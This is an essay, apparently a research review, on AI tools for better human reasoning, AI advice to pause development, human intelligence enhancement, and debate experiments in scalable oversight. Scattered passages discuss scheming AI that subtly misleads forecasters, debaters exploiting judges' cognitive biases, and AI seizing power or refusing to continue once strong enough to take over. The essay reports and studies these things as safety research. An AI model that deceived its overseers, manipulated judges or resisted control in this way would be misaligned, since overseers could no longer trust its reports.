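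Finnveden lists scalable oversight as one way to use AI to improve human reasoning. A model trained only to predict share prices might develop powerful ways of reasoning about the world, but its developer would see only the predicted prices. Debate and similar methods could draw out more of what such a model has learned. They could also produce what he calls asymmetric persuasion, in which AI is much better at convincing people of true things than of false ones. People could then doubt an AI's unsupported claims but still accept a conclusion after spot-checking the steps behind it.

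### Forecasting

With "ambient superforecasting", one of Forethought's designs, a person would type in a question as they would in a search engine and get back a probability as reliable as one from the best human forecasters. Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* also describes scenario planning, which explores where a course of action might lead, and automated analysis of public information about what powerful actors are doing. The safety reviewer would gain most from conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious incident within a year if the company releases the model now and the chance if it tests for three more months first.

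Finnveden sketched how developers might build such a forecaster. For tomorrow's news, AI systems can write the questions, forecast the answers and check them against the next day's paper, which gives developers plenty of training data. There is less data for events between one and twelve months away. For these, developers could instead have different systems reason in different ways, see which ways produce the best forecasts, and train systems to use them. For anything more than a year away, developers would have no results to train on and would depend on human ratings. The raters would draw on what had worked for the one-to-twelve-month forecasts, so Finnveden wants people to be able to understand those lessons, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed.

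Researchers could also use medium-range questions to test whether people notice deception. One team would make the AI's advice as subtly misleading as possible. If people then made terrible forecasts, Finnveden thinks they should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead them about longer-range questions.

Researchers can save time by having a model forecast events that have already happened, which Finnveden calls past-casting. The model must have seen only text from before those events. Keeping later information out is surprisingly hard, because people edit web pages after publishing them. Finnveden describes one team that let its system search only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut it off from most of the web. If researchers mistake a new page for an old one, the model may see the answer, whereas the opposite mistake loses them a little data.

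### Tracing claims and checking arguments

People take most of their beliefs about the world from others. *A Full Epistemic Stack* gives the example of Hawaii's climate, which many people have some reason to know about but few can observe. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool for tracing provenance that would split a document into single claims and follow each one through its citations to the original data. It would rate every link in the chain and look for groups of sources that only cite one another. If a reviewer used it on a safety case, it might show that twenty apparently separate tests rest on one assumption. However, the tool's own mistakes could accumulate, because each AI judgement would build on earlier ones.

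Other designs rate speakers or add context to claims. A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each kind. People could game it by saying only dull things or by deleting statements that later looked bad, so Forethought suggests also recording who makes interesting claims and who deletes past statements. "Community notes for everything" would extend a feature of the social network X, where a correction appears under a post if a large share of readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. AI would write the notes and predict which ones readers would approve, so a correction could appear before a falsehood spread.

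A rhetoric highlighter would mark loaded language, selective quotation and citations that do not support the claim. Forethought's rough costing of this tool assumes a reader who gets through 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences to a page. If the AI makes five checks on each sentence and produces 1,000 tokens, or fragments of text, for each check, an hour's reading takes

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens,

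which would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds. That is too much for casual reading but could be trivial for a safety case. A community note would cost between one and ten cents. On a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent each.

Finnveden proposes other checks, such as searching a person's views for contradictions or showing how people with different politics would answer an argument. He also cites Tom Davidson's suggestion to train AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Such a detector would target the weakness that judge hacking exploits. Developers could train it only on questions with known answers, but Finnveden is optimistic that it would also work on questions without them.

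Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people say. Where lying is common and unpunished, an honest politician gains little from honesty. If anyone can check a claim in seconds, lying becomes riskier, and people who speak honestly make the remaining lies easier to spot. Forethought compares this to corruption, which can also settle at a high or a low level. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Forethought's essay, agreed that AI could vastly expand the clerical work of checking, but thought motivation might be the larger part of the problem. People who feel threatened often use claims to show loyalty to a group. Large amounts of fake material can also lead them to conclude, correctly, that they cannot tell what is true, and a checking tool does little for people who have stopped trying to find out.

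### Angels on the shoulder

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes five tools for individual decisions, which it calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One of them, the guardian angel, watches a person's e-mail, documents and calendar and steps in when they are about to do something they may regret. Suppose the safety reviewer is about to approve a long report late on a Friday, with one section unread. The system might detect the hurry, ask a question or two, and offer to send the report to a second reader. It could also do nothing or give an explicit warning, depending on how serious the problem looked.

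Deep briefing would work like an expert chief of staff. After a short conversation about the decision, the system would study similar cases, identify who stands to gain or lose, test the options and write a brief that states how confident the system is in each point. The reviewer could expand any section or change an assumption and see the updated analysis. Forethought wants people to keep making the decision because it worries that handing over too many could gradually leave humanity without power. A personalised tutor would instead teach the reviewer the subject, working out what they do not know and fitting lessons into the working day.

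A reflection coach would ask questions, push back on doubtful answers and help people separate what they want from what they think they ought to want. An aligned recommender would choose reading and videos based on what a person still considered worthwhile several days later. These delayed ratings would capture later regret, which the thumbs-up clicks used for GPT-4o did not. But they are harder to collect, and Forethought thinks developers may already need a good system to gather the data that would make it good.

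The five tools aim at different kinds of wisdom. Deep briefing and the guardian angel would mainly raise assisted accuracy, while the tutor is meant to build lasting skill and the coach to improve judgement about ends. Experiments have to show whether any tool achieves its aim. Even a tool that achieves its aim may have mixed results for people other than its user. Forethought acknowledges that people can make decisions they fully endorse that are bad for the world, but it leans towards thinking that when people make better decisions by their own standards, the results are better overall.

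Users would also need to place unusual trust in the angels. The coach would build a psychological map of its user, and the guardian angel might read their keystrokes. Forethought warns of "fallen angels", similar tools that constrain or manipulate people, and suggests keeping personal data on the user's own device where possible. Some of the people who would benefit most may be the least willing to try such a tool, because their beliefs are already fixed. Forethought thinks this would matter especially among decision-makers in governments and AI companies.

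### Mediating groups

People who each have good advice can still fail to agree. "Fast facilitation", another of the designs in Forethought's series, would have AI find a group's main points of agreement and dispute and help it reach a decision that everyone can accept. The AI could question each member privately, draft a proposal and revise it in response to objections, so that hundreds of people could deliberate without each having to address the group. Researchers have begun to test AI mediation with real groups.

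Forethought also imagines AI negotiators that search for bargains for each side, and neutral systems that each side could trust with its secrets. A monitoring system might confirm that a rival company had kept to an agreed limit on training without revealing anything else about its work. Companies that want to slow down but fear being overtaken need this assurance. Price-fixing cartels and people plotting a coup could use similar tools to trust one another, so the value of a coordination tool depends heavily on who can use it and for what.

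It is also hard to judge how well a mediator has done. *Facilitation in the AI Era*, from Google's Jigsaw unit, notes that facilitation has no universally agreed definition. The Open Facilitation Library, which collects reusable methods for AI facilitators, says the field lacks a common way to evaluate them, and the project is developing open benchmarks. Until developers have a common way to evaluate mediators, they may reward them for speed or participants' satisfaction, even though a group can quickly reach an agreement that pleases its members but is vague or mistaken.

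### Loops that improve reasoning and loops that damage it

The timing of these tools matters more if society does not reliably correct its own mistakes. Forethought argues that it may not, because good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. Good information and sound methods help people notice what else would improve their thinking. Forethought sees this pattern in the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment, and sees bad reasoning reinforcing itself in cults that make members cut contact with friends who question the group.

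AI adds its own feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so the earlier models' errors can become training data. Early AI products also shape what customers expect. If people get used to an assistant that flatters them, fewer customers will want one that doesn't.

Much of the damage AI does to human reasoning could be unintended. AI may make the world change faster than people can follow, even with AI's help. It can produce large numbers of plausible falsehoods on subjects where it cannot help people check them. People who rely on AI may also lose skills. A company that trains a model to increase its profits may give it a bias that no one chose. Some people will do damage on purpose, through tailored propaganda, surveillance that makes people afraid to think aloud, or masses of readable reports that bury an awkward fact.

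Some people may use AI to avoid learning that they are wrong. Finnveden describes users who tell their AI assistants to shield them from arguments for views they find reprehensible, and so lose the chance to discover if such a view is right. Communities could press their members to use such filters. In the speculative fiction piece *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, Gooen (2025) imagines AI systems helping people keep false beliefs indefinitely, and asks whether systems that rationalise bad beliefs could outmatch systems that offer good ones.

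In the past, two things limited such loops. Keeping up a deception took many willing helpers, and the worse it became, the more opposition it provoked. People and institutions also adapted, for instance by no longer trusting a source that had misled them. Forethought thinks AI could weaken both limits, because machines can replace the helpers and the information people face may change faster than institutions do. In its view, it is "decently likely" that public reasoning becomes either much better or much worse than it has ever been.

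These feedback loops would have limits, because people are not infinitely suggestible and events eventually contradict some false beliefs. The good and bad loops may also not be equally likely to keep reinforcing themselves. In one of Forethought's scenarios, workers drift into separate AI-filtered bubbles before employers or regulators respond. In another, readers adopt tools that trace sources and politicians adapt with subtler wording, but sources remain hard to fake and readers benefit overall. Both scenarios are sketches, and the historical cases show only that such loops exist. The urgency of the whole programme depends on how strong the AI versions will be, which is still an open question.

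### From model ability to development effort to compute

Few people use AI tools designed to improve reasoning, even though good ones would be valuable. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that two years earlier the main obstacle was the quality of the models. Model quality still limits the tools, but Forethought is confident that developers could already build several very useful ones that they have not built. The bigger obstacle now is a shortage of people willing to do the work.

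That shortage may not last, because AI is taking over more of software design and development. Once developers can turn compute directly into research and engineering, anyone with enough of it will be able to build strong tools quickly. Small groups with good intentions could then fall behind rich companies and governments. Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives focus on publicly evaluating the tools that richer ones build, which may cost less than building rival tools.

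Compute would not remove two other bottlenecks. People have to adopt the right tools and trust them to the right degree, and developers need some way to tell whether a tool works. AI coding agents became good partly because a program can be run and tested. There is no comparable test for whether a philosophical distinction has clarified a problem or only made the reader feel that it has.

Where that signal is missing, more research could make a tool worse. Forethought calls this danger epistemic misalignment, in which a powerful tool steers people's thinking away from the truth in ways they fail to detect. Developers could bring in human raters, but human labour becomes relatively more expensive as machines take over other work. They could use AI raters instead, but early errors could then compound, as they can in recursive reward modelling. Improving human reasoning with AI therefore still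 requires good oversight.

The other main danger is trust lock-in, in which an early tool wins a following it does not deserve and keeps it, perhaps by recommending itself. This seems to count against releasing tools early. Forethought replies that some tool will be first in any case, and that if people who worry about lock-in hold back, they leave the advantage to those who do not. The two dangers affect different tools to different degrees:

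| Tool | Main worry | What could help early |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Epistemic misalignment is a lesser concern, because events test the forecasts | Models trained only on data from before a strict cutoff date |
| Tracking misinformation | A widely trusted judge of truth that does not deserve the trust | Open methods that outsiders can audit |
| Conceptual research | Persuasive answers that nobody can check | Training methods with some reason to lead to truth, studied for ways they could fail |

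Some preparation takes human time, which more compute may not shorten. Researchers could start now to collect examples of wise decisions or record how experts argue through a question. Finnveden advises against work that larger models or commercial investment will soon make redundant. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman, whom Finnveden credits with many of his ideas, discusses whether wise AI advisers need dedicated projects or will come with larger models anyway.

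### Who builds and pays for the tools

Companies, non-profit organisations and volunteers are building AI tools for reasoning and deliberation. X already publishes notes written by bots, which need the same approval from readers as notes written by people. Elicit works on AI for research and reasoning, and its *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?* describes a system that takes a question, such as what would happen if California tried to secede, makes it precise and lays out the possible scenarios. Jigsaw and the Open Facilitation Library work on tools for groups.

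Forecasting has had the clearest support. By August 2024, according to Finnveden, the funder Open Philanthropy had paid FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to answer difficult questions, to develop tests of AI forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus was running a series of bot-only contests. Finnveden also wanted AI companies to start their own teams, because these companies will have access to the best models first and their leaders will make some of the most important decisions.

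Forethought says AI companies, large philanthropic funders and governments are the most likely to fund the computing that the best tools will need, but may not yet see this work as a priority. Commercial incentives can also work against these tools. A social network funded by advertising loses revenue when a recommender persuades users to put down their phones, and it may block software that filters its feed. Forethought suggests starting with buyers who already pay to avoid mistakes, such as finance and law firms.

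Many people already ask ordinary chatbots for the advice that specialised reasoning tools would give. If the specialised tools turn out to be no better, Forethought thinks it would best achieve its aims by persuading chatbot companies to improve their products. The most widely used tools for human reasoning would then belong to companies that also profit from building more powerful AI.

### AI advice to slow down

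That conflict of interest matters most in decisions about how fast to develop AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude now writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and that the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. If AI systems become able to design better successors, which then design their own (recursive self-improvement), progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to follow it (an intelligence explosion). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control of AI. The company also suggests that models might be wise enough to halt development if they could not find a way to make it safe.

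Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, sets out the conditions under which AI advice could lead people to slow AI development. AI advisers would have to earn people's trust by using reliable methods. Advisers built by different companies would also need enough common ground for their users to trust one another's reasoning. If an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, such advisers would warn against it, and everyone would hear similar advice and know that others had heard it too.

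Goldhaber imagines two ways this could work. Members of the public might each learn that they stood to lose, realise that almost everyone else had learned the same, and together demand a halt. Governments might see that each had a motive to sabotage the others' AI projects, and use their AI advisers to design hardware checks and institutions that made restraint safe. He insists that nobody should build advisers to argue for a halt, because people would rightly stop trusting an adviser whose answer had been decided in advance. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains its models to play down the danger.

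Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) proposes making AI better at strategy to improve safety. A strategically competent AI might realise that it is not good enough at alignment or philosophy to improve itself safely, and help people bring about a global pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy. He thinks strategy may be easier to teach because the goal is clearer, although both offer little feedback from reality. He adds that the plan could backfire if the AI is not aligned, because better strategy would also make it better at seizing power.

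An AI system might have its own reasons to hesitate before improving itself. If it builds a more capable successor, it faces an alignment problem too, since the successor may not share its aims. Salib (2026) makes this argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenging the standard assumption that any AI able to improve itself would do so because greater ability helps with almost any goal. But this reluctance would only partly protect people because, as Salib notes, humans might build dangerous superintelligent systems without AI's help.

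One commenter on Dai's essay objected that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence now but lack the power to coordinate the world, so another warning would add little unless it came from a source that rivals trusted equally. The same commenter expected developers to train models not to protest, which would mean an AI could refuse to continue only once it was strong enough to take over. Another commenter worried that such training would succeed and bias models against accurate assessments of the risk. People would then have no easy way to tell whether reassurance from their AI advisers reflected the evidence or the training.

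Goldhaber's own doubts include flattery, the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise, and groups that falsely advertise their AI as truthful. He also concedes that building an adviser people can trust may take much longer than building a more intelligent one, in which case the warning could come too late.

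## Making people more intelligent

Tools can help a person reach a better decision, but the person still has to recognise a good answer. Some writers on AI risk think that people cannot recognise good answers about superintelligence, however good their tools, and want people to become much more intelligent before anyone builds it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on enhancement, accepts that search engines and mathematical proof have helped people think, but doubts that more aids of this kind will be enough, because nobody understands human thinking well enough to find its faults and fix them.

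### Stopping AI development first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe alignment as solvable in principle but beyond people's present ability. Their main worry is that people cannot tell when they have solved it. Alchemists felt close to making gold, but that feeling had little to do with whether they could. Scientists often keep a mistaken theory until experiments force them to give it up, but a failed experiment with superintelligence could leave nobody alive to correct the theory.

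Yudkowsky and Soares also reject leaving the work to AI. An AI able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would itself be dangerous, and people would have no reliable way to check its solution. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer researchers somewhat more capable than Einstein or John von Neumann. Such people would still make mistakes, but they might notice when they were rationalising and stop being systematically overconfident about unfamiliar problems. Einstein worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks showed its effects. His success shows that such insight is possible, but it does not show that more intelligent people reliably have the self-knowledge the plan needs.

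Enhanced researchers would need years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares want all frontier AI development to stop first. They say enhancement cannot succeed during an AI race, because even brilliant researchers would lose to companies willing to build unaligned systems. They regard enhancement as the most promising of several ways to use a halt, and invite people who dislike the idea to support the halt anyway.

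Enhanced people might come to want different things from everyone else, which is known as value drift. Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely if the enhancement is modest, because these people would still have the same kind of brain and emotions as other humans. They worry more that a group responsible for building superintelligence might seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in an institution with good incentives. A commenter on *New cause area*, a 2026 essay by Benson-Tilsen, thought that brilliant humans might be more dangerous than unaligned AI, because tribal loyalty and bias drive them. The commenter suggested offering free enhancement to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, but admitted that someone would have to define moral improvement.

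### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, asks whether human intelligence amplification would raise or lower the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that could improve itself and would probably take over the world. He begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reversal test. Someone who thinks more intelligence would increase the risk should say whether less would reduce it. If they think it wouldn't, they must believe that people already have roughly the ideal level, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless something explains it.

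Benson-Tilsen does not consider this a proof. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), where he argues against his own view, he offers the explanation that laws and social customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken society's control over dangerous technology. This is a reason to avoid fast change, but a much weaker reason to avoid a gradual increase in intelligence.

Benson-Tilsen next argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Making nuclear material melt down is likewise easier than getting usable energy from it. People who want powerful AI can build a system, see how it falls short and try again, but those who want a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they have to understand the problem before they build. He concludes that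 extra intelligence would help people do great good more than it would help them do great harm.

One worry is that many of the smarter people would work on AI and speed it up. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some would, but replies that society steering its cleverest people into dangerous work is a hard problem in its own right, and that solving it may also take more intelligence. He expects smarter AI researchers to find the danger harder to ignore. A person who understands how viruses spread will recoil from a used needle even though the virus is invisible, and he thinks a better understanding of AI could make its risks feel just as concrete. Researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of plainly more able people. And if human geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it.

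*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons to expect the opposite. Work on AI capabilities offers quick experiments and ideas that combine easily, so many fairly clever people can contribute at once. Alignment research has less feedback and more steps that must be done in sequence, and it may depend more on patience and wisdom. Moderate enhancement could therefore help capabilities most. Regulation might gain least, because it depends on persuading people and giving them time to adjust. Even if alignment and capabilities sped up equally, alignment would still lose the race, because it was already behind. These points seem stronger than his earlier replies as long as companies are paid to build more capable AI. This is one reason the case for enhancement depends so heavily on a halt.

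Benson-Tilsen also takes seriously the possibility that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control would endanger everyone nearby. Developers would probably try to raise IQ because it is easy to measure, and no comparable test of wisdom exists. One commenter pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 but almost none of them work on the risks of AI, which suggests that strategic judgement does not rise much with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen proposes making enhancement widely available, in the hope that some of the people who use it will also have qualities such as wisdom and strategic judgement.

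### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Parents using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay companies to rank their embryos by a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, modelled what parents gain by choosing the embryo with the highest score instead of an average one. For IQ, their model amounts to

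expected gain = k × √½ × r × 15.

Here k is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a group of random draws exceeds the average, which is 1.54 for ten draws. The factor √½, about 0.71, allows for the smaller genetic differences between embryos with the same parents. The score's accuracy, r, is the difference in intelligence between siblings, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in their scores. One standard deviation of IQ is 15 points.

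For a predictor from the embryo-testing company Herasight, the published value of r is about 0.45, after a correction for the unreliability of short intelligence tests. The expected gain is then

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 7 IQ points.

Without the correction, r is about 0.36 and the gain is about 6 points. Herasight's own employees produced these figures and have kept part of their method secret, so outsiders cannot fully check them. The result is more than double the 3 points that Karavani and colleagues estimated for ten embryos in 2019. The gain may not grow much further, since Gwern's *Embryo selection* puts the ceiling for scores built from common genetic variants at about 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains that even an ideal score of this kind could predict only the share of the differences between siblings that these variants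 account for.

Most couples would gain less, because a typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos. Even among patients with the best prospects, *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) counted 1,722 embryos in 310 cycles, or between five and six per cycle. With five embryos, k falls to 1.16 and the gain to between 5 and 6 points. The chosen embryo may also not result in a birth. *PEStimate* (2026) found that earlier models of screening for disease had overstated its benefits by ignoring this possibility.

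An average gain in IQ does not guarantee that a particular child will have an above-average IQ. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case in which two average parents choose from ten embryos, which raises the child's expected IQ by about 6 points. The child's IQ would probably fall between 88 and 125, with about a one-in-four chance of being below the population average.

A child from an embryo chosen today would be born in 2027 and could begin research between 2047 and 2052, at age 20 to 25. If every child gained 7 IQ points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. That could matter a great deal to science, but it would not produce a group of researchers more intelligent than Einstein. There may be cheaper methods if the aim is only to raise average intelligence. A commenter on *New cause area* estimated that reducing children's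 exposure to lead costs less than a dollar per IQ point.

### Germline editing and brain interfaces

Benson-Tilsen's goal in 2024 was to create many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. This would require germline engineering, in which scientists change or select the DNA of the cell that becomes a child. They might edit many genetic variants at once, or repeatedly select among cells grown in a laboratory. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* estimates that raising a polygenic score by ten standard deviations would add about 50 IQ points, because roughly a third of the change in the score would carry over to intelligence. The estimate extends patterns found in ordinary people to genomes no one has had, so it is far less certain than the figure for embryo selection.

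The main obstacle is that scientists do not yet know how to reliably set a cell's epigenetic marks, the chemical marks that control which genes are active. A cell with the desired DNA also needs the right marks to develop into a healthy baby. Editing many genes at once is also difficult, and Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly told SynBioBeta that it "may be quite a few years away". One comment on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggested that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong enhancement technically possible within five to ten years. Funding is far below that level. *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) describes the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plan to give $2–4 million in a year to human enhancement of all kinds.

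Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Brain-computer interfaces use electrodes to exchange signals with neurons, but nobody knows what signals a computer should send to make someone better at solving hard problems. Connecting distant parts of the brain might work better, since the brain already devotes much of its volume to long-range wiring. But current electrodes tend to kill more neurons than they record, so surgeons could not safely add as many connections as would probably be needed.

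| Route | Possible gain | State in 2026 | When enhanced people could do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 7 IQ points from ten embryos | On sale | 2047–2052 |
| Germline engineering | 50 points or more, on an untested estimate | Epigenetic step unsolved | About 2052–2062, if large-scale funding began now |
| Gene editing in adults | At most 30–45 points, on an optimistic estimate | No good way to reach enough brain cells | Unknown, probably decades |
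| Brain interfaces | Unknown | Under 10,000 connections, when over a million are probably necessary | Unknown, probably decades |

In his *FAQ* (2026), Benson-Tilsen says he does not expect adult methods to be faster than germline ones. Germline researchers can learn from the genes and test scores of people already alive, but adult methods need new experiments, each of which might take months or years. He would switch to adult enhancement if it had a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

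He is most wary of brain emulation, which would run a scanned human brain as software. Its developers would have to fill in many details that nobody understands, including some in the parts of the brain most involved in values, so value drift is a much greater danger than with a living brain. Partial success might also help people build AGI.

### Unequal access and concentrated power

Embryo selection is reaching the market before governments have decided how to control it, and *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026) calls it dangerously underregulated. IVF is expensive and physically demanding. The scores also work considerably worse for people without European ancestry (Carmi Lab, *Questions and answers on our paper*). In American children, Herasight's predictor kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among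 East Asians, although the East Asian sample was small. If the same loss applied between siblings, the 7-point gain would fall to between 4 and 5 points.

Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be cheap and open to everyone, partly because a small group with exclusive access could escape the majority's control. Even with open access, the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members rarely challenged one another, and the public might trust them too much. Another commenter on *New cause area* warned that groups who saw others as genetically inferior have committed atrocities, and that inventors cannot decide how a society will use their work. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct class, which is plausible for a gain of 7 points but much less so for a gain of 50.

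Open access also means giving up the safeguards that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. An institution can choose altruistic researchers and supervise them, but it has no such control over millions of enhanced people, some of whom may prefer to build AI.

### How long a pause would have to last

Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years. He argues in the *FAQ* that it is still worth speeding up. Suppose there is a fixed chance, h, each year that AGI arrives and kills everyone, and that enhanced people permanently end the danger once they are ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 then reduces the total risk by

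(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50.

This is about 5 percentage points if h is 5%, and 1 point if h is 10%. Even one point would be a large benefit when the whole of humanity is at stake. But on the same assumptions, humanity has only a 13% chance of lasting the 40 years if h is 5%, and a 1.5% chance if h is 10%. Most of the protection would come from a halt, which would raise the chance to 67% if it cut h to 1%.

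Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority, but says people also need a plan for ending it safely, because a pause holds off the danger without removing its cause. His own plan, to make people more intelligent, could make the pause harder to keep. Governments can detect the large data centres that train frontier models, but theoretical research is harder to detect because it needs only ideas and ordinary computers. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that enhanced people might speed up this kind of AI research more than most other kinds.

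## Whether unimproved judges can supervise stronger systems

Biological enhancement is unlikely to produce researchers for at least two decades, so people must supervise AI with roughly the abilities they already have. Researchers test whether those abilities are enough by asking people to judge arguments from stronger AI systems about questions with known answers. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many studies use weaker AI models instead. Most studies compare debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer that may be wrong. The comparison tests whether hearing an opponent makes judges more accurate.

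### Debate experiments from 2022 to 2024

Early experiments used questions about long stories and gave mixed results. According to Carro and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make human judges more accurate, whereas Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the story and the judges could not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same hidden-story design with AI debaters. Debate again beat consultancy, and human judges did better than AI judges under every arrangement. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the judges in that study became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models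 as judges. When these judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Part of the earlier advantage therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judges could not otherwise see.

### 507 human judges

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported five experiments with 507 people, recruited online, who judged claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. These included mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules) and supersonic aircraft. Someone who thinks no supersonic aircraft ever existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half the judges in each experiment to start with a false general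 belief like this one, to see whether debate corrected people or misled them.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose an answer, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, a single copy argued for one answer while the judge asked it questions. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

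Another group read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% for judges' answers before a debate. Carro and colleagues take the similarity to the first group's final score as a sign that the correction carried over to related questions. However, 58.4% was not reliably better than guessing.

The main result also seems to rest on a small sample. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval around the final accuracy of 57.6% would then be about 47% to 68%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrected mistakes than that it left judges more accurate than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. The nine-point gap between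 their final scores could be due to chance.

A judge who is right 58% of the time can still be useful for training if the errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of judgements. Errors that most judges share do not cancel out, and training amplifies them, as it does small biases among chatbot raters.

Developers might improve the signal by keeping only the verdicts that judges feel sure of. Carro and colleagues pooled judges who had read a debate on their question, including those who later discussed it in groups. Their accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74% among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, and 75% among those at 85 or more. The stricter cut-off kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence might also stop working once developers trained debaters against it, since consultancy had already raised judges' confidence without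 making them more accurate.

These debaters were not specially trained to win, and the answer to each question depended on a single fact. A safety case, by contrast, has many connected steps, and its author may have learned what persuades its readers.

### Rhetoric aimed at known biases

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study from the same month, tested what happens when one debater deliberately exploits judges' weaknesses. It used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote the arguments of one side, sometimes the truthful one, and left the other side's unchanged. Each rewrite used one of four techniques: anchoring (making an early piece of information dominate), logical fallacies, professional-sounding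 jargon, or length.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The techniques moved judgements towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers measured this shift from a neutral starting point, so a side was about 17 points more likely to win when it used a technique than when its opponent did. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself because too few people saw each technique.

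Six AI models judged every rewritten debate, and Liu and colleagues kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on rhetoric chosen for its likely influence, and ordinary arguments would probably have less effect. But training a debater is also a selection process, and a much longer one, because the debater earns reward for whatever wins.

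The study's design makes its result hard to apply directly to debate as its proponents intend it. Only one side used each technique, whereas in a real debate both could, and some of the effects might cancel out. The study also had no consultancy condition, so it showed that an opponent does not remove the influence of rhetoric but did not test whether an opponent reduces it.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That gap is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but it may partly be due to differences in difficulty between the stories. The truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Over all four stories, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

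Some people resisted the rhetoric. About 30% of those who read a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side was using a technique, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among the 242 judges who explained their decisions, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Careful readers may be more likely both to notice rhetoric or focus on evidence and to judge well. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists, like those proposed for courtroom judges, that people would use to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before they vote.

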